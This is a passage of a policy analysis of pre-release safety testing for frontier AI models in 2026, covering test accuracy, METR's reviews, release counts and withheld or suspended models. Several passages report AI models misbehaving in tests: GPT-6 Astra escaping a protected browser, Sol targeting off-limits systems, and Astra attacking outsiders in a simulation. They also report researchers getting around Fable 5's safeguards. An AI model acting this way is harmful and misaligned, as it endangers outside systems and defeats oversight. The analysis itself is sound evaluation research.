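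The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after release, but attackers' methods improve too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for finding prompts that get past even the strongest defences. A model that resisted every attack known to its testers may fail against a new one a month later.

### What an outside reviewer could conclude

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards.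 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A report of "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 8.6%. If the assessment reported "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same finding would reduce that chance to about 1.2%.

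The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

METR reviewed another part of the report more thoroughly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. If so, Anthropic assessed the current risk correctly but missed that the models had crossed the threshold.

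### Precautionary decisions

When a test can't rule out a danger, a developer may act as if the danger were real. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 without definite evidence that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same with its own safeguards for ChatGPT agent two months later. Customers still got the models, so if these decisions were false alarms, the downsides were the expense of the safeguards and some wrongly refused questions.

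The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest thing to a check on Anthropic's decision, because its participants used models that included Opus 4, without safety filters. It found no clear benefit to beginners, so the precaution may have been unnecessary. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it didn't test whether the model would have helped people with more experience.

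Precautions can be justified even if most of them prove unnecessary. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safeguards costing $1 million would prevent $50 million of harm if it is. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the developer should add the safeguards, although they will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. But if the model is worth $10 million to society, withholding it to prevent the same harm would cost twice the expected benefit.

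Weak tests make precautionary decisions more common. If every new model scores too high for a test to rule out danger, the developer will apply the same safeguards to all of them. Testing then costs the developer as much as before (f_b in the economic theory) but no longer helps to distinguish one model from another (ρ is close to zero).

### How much accuracy more spending buys

Evaluators can spend more on repeating a test, having experts attack the model (red-teaming), or studying how much the model helps people. The table compares these options using the costs from the previous section, with expert time at the government rate of about $350,000 a year.

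| Method | Approximate cost | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine automated benchmarks, each run eight times | $36,000 | Ability on set tasks, and changes from earlier models | Abilities above the hardest task, and whether a score means real harm |
| Ten experts red-teaming for three weeks | $200,000 | Ways around safeguards, and behaviour that nobody had thought to test | Weaknesses that take longer to find |
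| Laboratory trial with 153 people | $1.9 million | Whether the model helps beginners do practical work | Small effects, and what newer models or skilled users can do |

None of these methods has a known error rate for dangerous models, so how much ρ rises from one row to the next is unknown. They also test different things. A laboratory trial can't replace red-teaming, for example, because it doesn't test whether safeguards can be bypassed.

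A simple formula shows how far repetition alone can go. Suppose that a test result equals a model's true danger plus two independent errors. One arises because the test measures something slightly different from danger, and the other is random and averages out over n runs. If the variance of true danger between models is 1, and the two errors have variances of v and e/n, then

ρ = 1/√(1 + v + e/n).

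The earlier estimate of how repetition improves accuracy left out v and set e to 1, so eight runs raised ρ from 0.71 to 0.94. If v is also 1, eight runs raise it only from 0.58 to 0.69, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.71. A better test that halved v would raise ρ to 0.78 with eight runs. These values are illustrative, but there is a limit to how much repetition can improve accuracy whenever a test measures something other than danger.

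Human studies have random error too, and reducing it is expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the biology trial would have needed about 630 participants, roughly four times as many as it had. At the trial's average cost per person, that many would cost $7.8 million, though the true figure would be lower because much of the cost was fixed. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many people as detecting a doubling. Recording how far each participant got, as Hong and colleagues did, provides more information than recording only who finished, and it costs much less than adding participants.

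Evaluators can also get more access and use more expert time. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data. Much of that evidence could still plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions.

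Evaluators can spend less by using expensive methods only where cheap ones leave doubt. Giving 20 models both the automated benchmarks and the expert red-teaming in the table would cost about $4.7 million. If the benchmarks clear 16 of them and experts examine only the other four, the total is about $1.5 million. The benchmarks have to be strict for this to be safe, because experts will never examine a dangerous model that the benchmarks clear. The saving shrinks as models improve, and disappears once the benchmarks no longer clear any.

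## The record of model releases as testing has increased

Governments and developers added evaluation gates between 2023 and 2026, while releases of frontier models rose or held steady by most definitions of the term. Releases should have fallen if the gates greatly reduced the number of frontier models. Other things changed in those years too, so individual cases in which a gate delayed a model are better evidence than the totals.

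### Counting releases

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of 1 September 2026, its data cover 230 models released between early 2023 and 13 August 2026. The table shows how many of these models there were in total, how many scored close to the best model at the time, and how many set a new record. The last two counts start with GPT-4, in March 2023.

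| Period | All models | Within 10 points of the best | Within 5 points | New records | Gates introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | White House commitments, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, Chinese registration |
| 2024 | 62 | 37 | 19 | 6 | Google DeepMind's own policy, first US agreements on government testing |
| 2025 | 60 | 51 | 26 | 7 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
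| 1 January–13 August 2025 | 43 | 35 | 17 | 4 | |
| 1 January–13 August 2026 | 58 | 39 | 15 | 4 | California's SB 53, more US agreements, Executive Order 14409 |

Between the first seven and a half months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, the total number of releases rose by 35%. The number of models within ten points of the best rose by 11%, the number within five points fell by 12%, from 17 to 15, and the number of records stayed the same. Whether frontier releases went up or down therefore depends on how close to the best a model must be to count as frontier. The fall from 17 to 15 could also easily be due to chance.

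Part of that fall comes from faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model, which didn't reason at length before answering. A five-point gain used to take ten months and now takes about four. A developer six months behind the leader would have had frontier models by this definition in early 2024 but not in 2026, even if it released the same number of models.

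The data cover only models with benchmark scores, and they list different sizes of the same model separately, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appears three times. They leave out Mythos, the best-known model that a developer restricted.

Another approach is to count models by the computing power used to train them. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* covers systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in Californian law. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. As computing gets cheaper, more models pass a fixed threshold like this, regardless of what happens at the frontier. Such counts also miss some closed models because their developers keep the training details secret.

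Nearly all of the 2026 rise in Epoch AI's total came from China, whose developers went from 8 models to 22 between the two periods, while everyone else went from 35 to 36. The number of developers at the frontier fell. Seven released a model within five points of the best in 2024 and seven in 2025, but only four had by mid-August 2026: OpenAI with seven models, Anthropic with six, and Google and xAI with one each. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements on government testing since 2024, longer than their American rivals, so testing hasn't stopped them from leading. But they also have more money than most rivals, so their lead doesn't show that testing costs little.

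### Why the totals can hide an effect

Release gates can block many models even while the number released rises. Investment in AI, the supply of computing power and customer demand all grew between 2023 and 2026, and each would have increased releases by itself. Suppose this growth alone would have raised the number of models within ten points of the best from 35 to 50. Since the actual number was 39, gates or something else would have removed 11. If growth alone would have raised it to 39, gates removed none. Nobody has observed the same market without gates, so the totals don't show how many models gates removed.

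Gates and releases could also increase together even if each gate reduced the number of releases. In 2026 the US government added gates because models had become much better at cyberattacks, and the same progress gave developers more to release. Most American gates were also voluntary, so a developer could refuse a test it expected to be very burdensome.

The model by Zhang and colleagues predicts that a higher cost per release makes each developer wait longer between versions. Epoch AI's data show no consistent sign of longer waits. OpenAI released 13 models on seven different days in the 2025 period and 11 models on six days in the 2026 period, while Anthropic went from four models on three days to seven models on seven days. The cost of testing may have been too small to affect the pace of releases, or a faster pace may have become more profitable for other reasons.

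Testing can delay each release with little effect on the number of models released per year. Suppose a developer releases a model every eight weeks and a new test adds two weeks to each. If work on the next model continues during the test, the developer still releases 6.5 models a year, each two weeks late. The interval grows to ten weeks and the total falls to 5.2 only if the test also delays work on the next model.

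Gaps between record-setting models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Epoch AI's data include no new record in the 65 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. During that period, the government restricted one developer's release and another model missed its schedule. But 104 days passed between the records of December 2024 and March 2025, before either of those events.

### Withheld, delayed and suspended models

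The table lists the main cases from 2026.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted, then altered for the public | Anthropic | About two months |
| Fable 5 | Suspended after release | US government | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Restricted | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, altered and partly restricted | OpenAI | About four weeks after the first worrying test result |
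| GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped | OpenAI | Not released |
| New Anthropic models, November | Delayed | Anthropic | No date announced |

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but withheld it from the public, partly because the company considered it too good at getting past cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Selected institutions got early access so that they could prepare for a wider release, according to Tom's Hardware. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards against misuse. The restrictions therefore changed who could use the model and what they could do with it, but didn't keep it off the market permanently. Since danger was only part of the reason for withholding the model, it may not explain the whole two-month delay.

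Fable 5 was suspended after its release, so the suspension did not block a release. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards.

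According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had together already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the Amazon method was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. If that is right, the suspension was a false alarm. But Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether it was.

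The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again from 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic would now give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, so the intervention strengthened pre-release testing for later models.

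Two weeks into the suspension, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term norm. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government customers' names and received feedback. It quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime. OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market.

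The limited preview began on 26 June. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after further testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and all three versions went on general sale on 9 July. The request may have delayed the full launch by less than 13 days, because OpenAI had two more weeks of human testing to do before it. The delay moves three models from the second quarter's count to the third's but doesn't change the total for the year.

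GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a test result delaying a release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyberattack ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that in one expert assessment, the model broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

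OpenAI had used the extra weeks to change the model and its safeguards. When it tested attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on July's attack on Hugging Face, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That result looks less reassuring given that Astra attempted attacks on outsiders in 32% of runs in a later simulation by the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also warned that its new monitoring would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work after the release.

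GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these models that a developer finished, intended to release and then withheld entirely. OpenAI withheld it in late September, but the gap in the company's range was short. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described three separate decisions Anthropic made in November, only one of which is a pre-release gate. That one is a pause on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. The pause has pushed back some launches, according to a passage from the essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), but the passage doesn't give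 the number of models or an end date. In the same passage, Amodei writes that Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The third decision was to put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the essay's own wording, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), ties them to training, as does Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

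Both companies had also interrupted training in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks. These interruptions can delay later models, but they don't show how many finished models were withheld from customers because of pre-release testing.

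A company may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than its test results. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. It told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026), but it isn't clear whether the company had intended to release it.

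In an earlier case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's new open-weight models in July 2025 for extra safety tests, and they came out on 5 August. Delays can also have other causes. Meta postponed its Llama 4 Behemoth model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to the Wall Street Journal.

These cases suggest that pre-release gates on frontier models have mostly delayed or altered models and rarely stopped them. But the public record is incomplete. A company that abandons a model at the planning stage because testing would cost too much has no reason to announce it, and this is the effect Del Prato and Zacchia's theory predicts most firmly. A company that needed more time anyway may also prefer to give safety as the reason for a delay.

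### China and Europe

China has had a compulsory pre-release check for longer than any other major market. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots open to the public. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets out the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

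The two refusal limits are unusual because they cap misses and false alarms separately, so a developer can't pass just by making the model refuse more. However, the tests mainly cover forbidden content, including political content, so a model could pass them all and still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the register, had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Hundreds of services have therefore launched despite the compulsory test, though it may have delayed some. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first approvals came through.

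The regulator publishes approvals but not refusals, so its register can't be used to calculate what share of applicants failed. Many approved services are narrow applications rather than new frontier models. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can publish a model's weights or sell access abroad without registering a service at home. The rapid growth in Chinese releases in Epoch AI's data is therefore weak evidence that registration is harmless.

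In Europe, several products have arrived late or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, after both launches, though companies may have been anticipating them.

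Privacy law is a more likely cause. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) describes a study that points to data protection rules. These rules govern how companies handle personal information and would apply even if nobody evaluated models for danger. Anyone who compares European and American launch dates without separating privacy law from testing law will blame testing for delays that privacy rules caused.

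European law may have played no part in the EU's long wait for Mythos, which Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes. Anthropic was restricting the model everywhere, and American organisations were the first to get it back after the June suspension.

### Whether ungated models take the place of gated ones

Stopping a model does less good, and less harm, if people can use a similar one instead. For ordinary customers, the closest replacement is usually another closed model. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available. Attackers have more reason to choose an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them or cut them off.

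How long a gate can keep an ability from attackers depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's scale when it came out on 16 July 2026. A closed model first passed that score on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone, the lag could plausibly be anywhere from about three to seven months. By the same method, the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025.

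Later estimates fall in the same range. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model about three months behind the best closed ones in December. For cyberattack ability, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Amodei writes in his essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

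Most of the delays in the table of cases were much shorter than these lags, so open models of equal ability couldn't have replaced GPT-5.6 during its 13 days of restricted access. But if a gate held a model back for a year, open models would probably catch up before the year ended. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave defenders some months' head start in finding and fixing software flaws, but it couldn't keep similar abilities out of circulation indefinitely.

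The open models themselves may also change. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase. The model that people could download from November was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

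If a model has only been taught to refuse, an attacker who strips away the refusals can use the ability underneath. Removing the relevant training material avoids this, but someone with the weights and suitable data can train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's decision shows that a developer of open models may accept a weaker product for the sake of safety, even though no American pre-release check applied to it.

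A gate does less good, and less harm, if an open model replaces the one it stops. In the earlier example with 20 models already built, gate A was worth having if a dangerous model would do more than 75 of harm. If an open model would do 60% as much harm whenever the gate stopped the dangerous one, the gate would prevent only 40% of the harm, and the threshold would rise to 187.5. If the open model also replaced 60% of the benefits lost when the gate stops a model, the threshold would be 125. A developer or regulator that ignores replacement will therefore overestimate both the harm a gate prevents and the benefits buyers lose because of it.

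### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would have to find developers that faced different pre-release requirements for reasons unrelated to their models or prospects. Researchers could, for example, compare models just above and just below a legal threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations used in training. If the duties above the threshold are expensive, an unusual number of models should appear just below it. Researchers would need reliable figures for training compute, which developers of closed models often keep secret, and would have to check that nothing else changes at the same threshold.

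An experiment would provide stronger evidence. A government testing centre with too few staff to examine every model thoroughly could choose at random which models get the full set of tests, or which it tests first. Any later difference in release dates, safeguards or withdrawals would be due to the testing. The centre would have to exempt models that already looked dangerous from the random selection, so the results would apply only to the rest.

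Counting releases would be a poor way to measure a gate's effect. In 2025 developers released 26 models within five points of the best. If a gate reduced such releases by a fifth, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 350 releases before the gate to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At the 2025 rate, that would take more than 13 years, and the comparison would need an equally long period with the gate in place. The true requirement is higher, because the calculation assumes that releases are independent and developers often release several models at once.

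Researchers could learn more from fewer models by following each one from planning to withdrawal. They would record when training started, when the developer first planned to release the model, what each test found, what changed as a result and who eventually got access. They would have to include abandoned projects, and developers would need to write down the planned release date before seeing any test results. Otherwise, a developer could describe an ordinary delay as a precaution, or hide a real delay by changing the planned date.

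Researchers would also have to track what users did instead. Fable 5's suspension is an unusually good case to study because it began suddenly, for a reason unrelated to demand, and ended 19 days later. Researchers could use daily sales data from a marketplace such as OpenRouter to see whether customers moved to Anthropic's other models, to rivals or to open models, and whether they came back. To estimate the effect on harm, they would also need records of attacks that identify the model used, because sales data can't show what attackers did.
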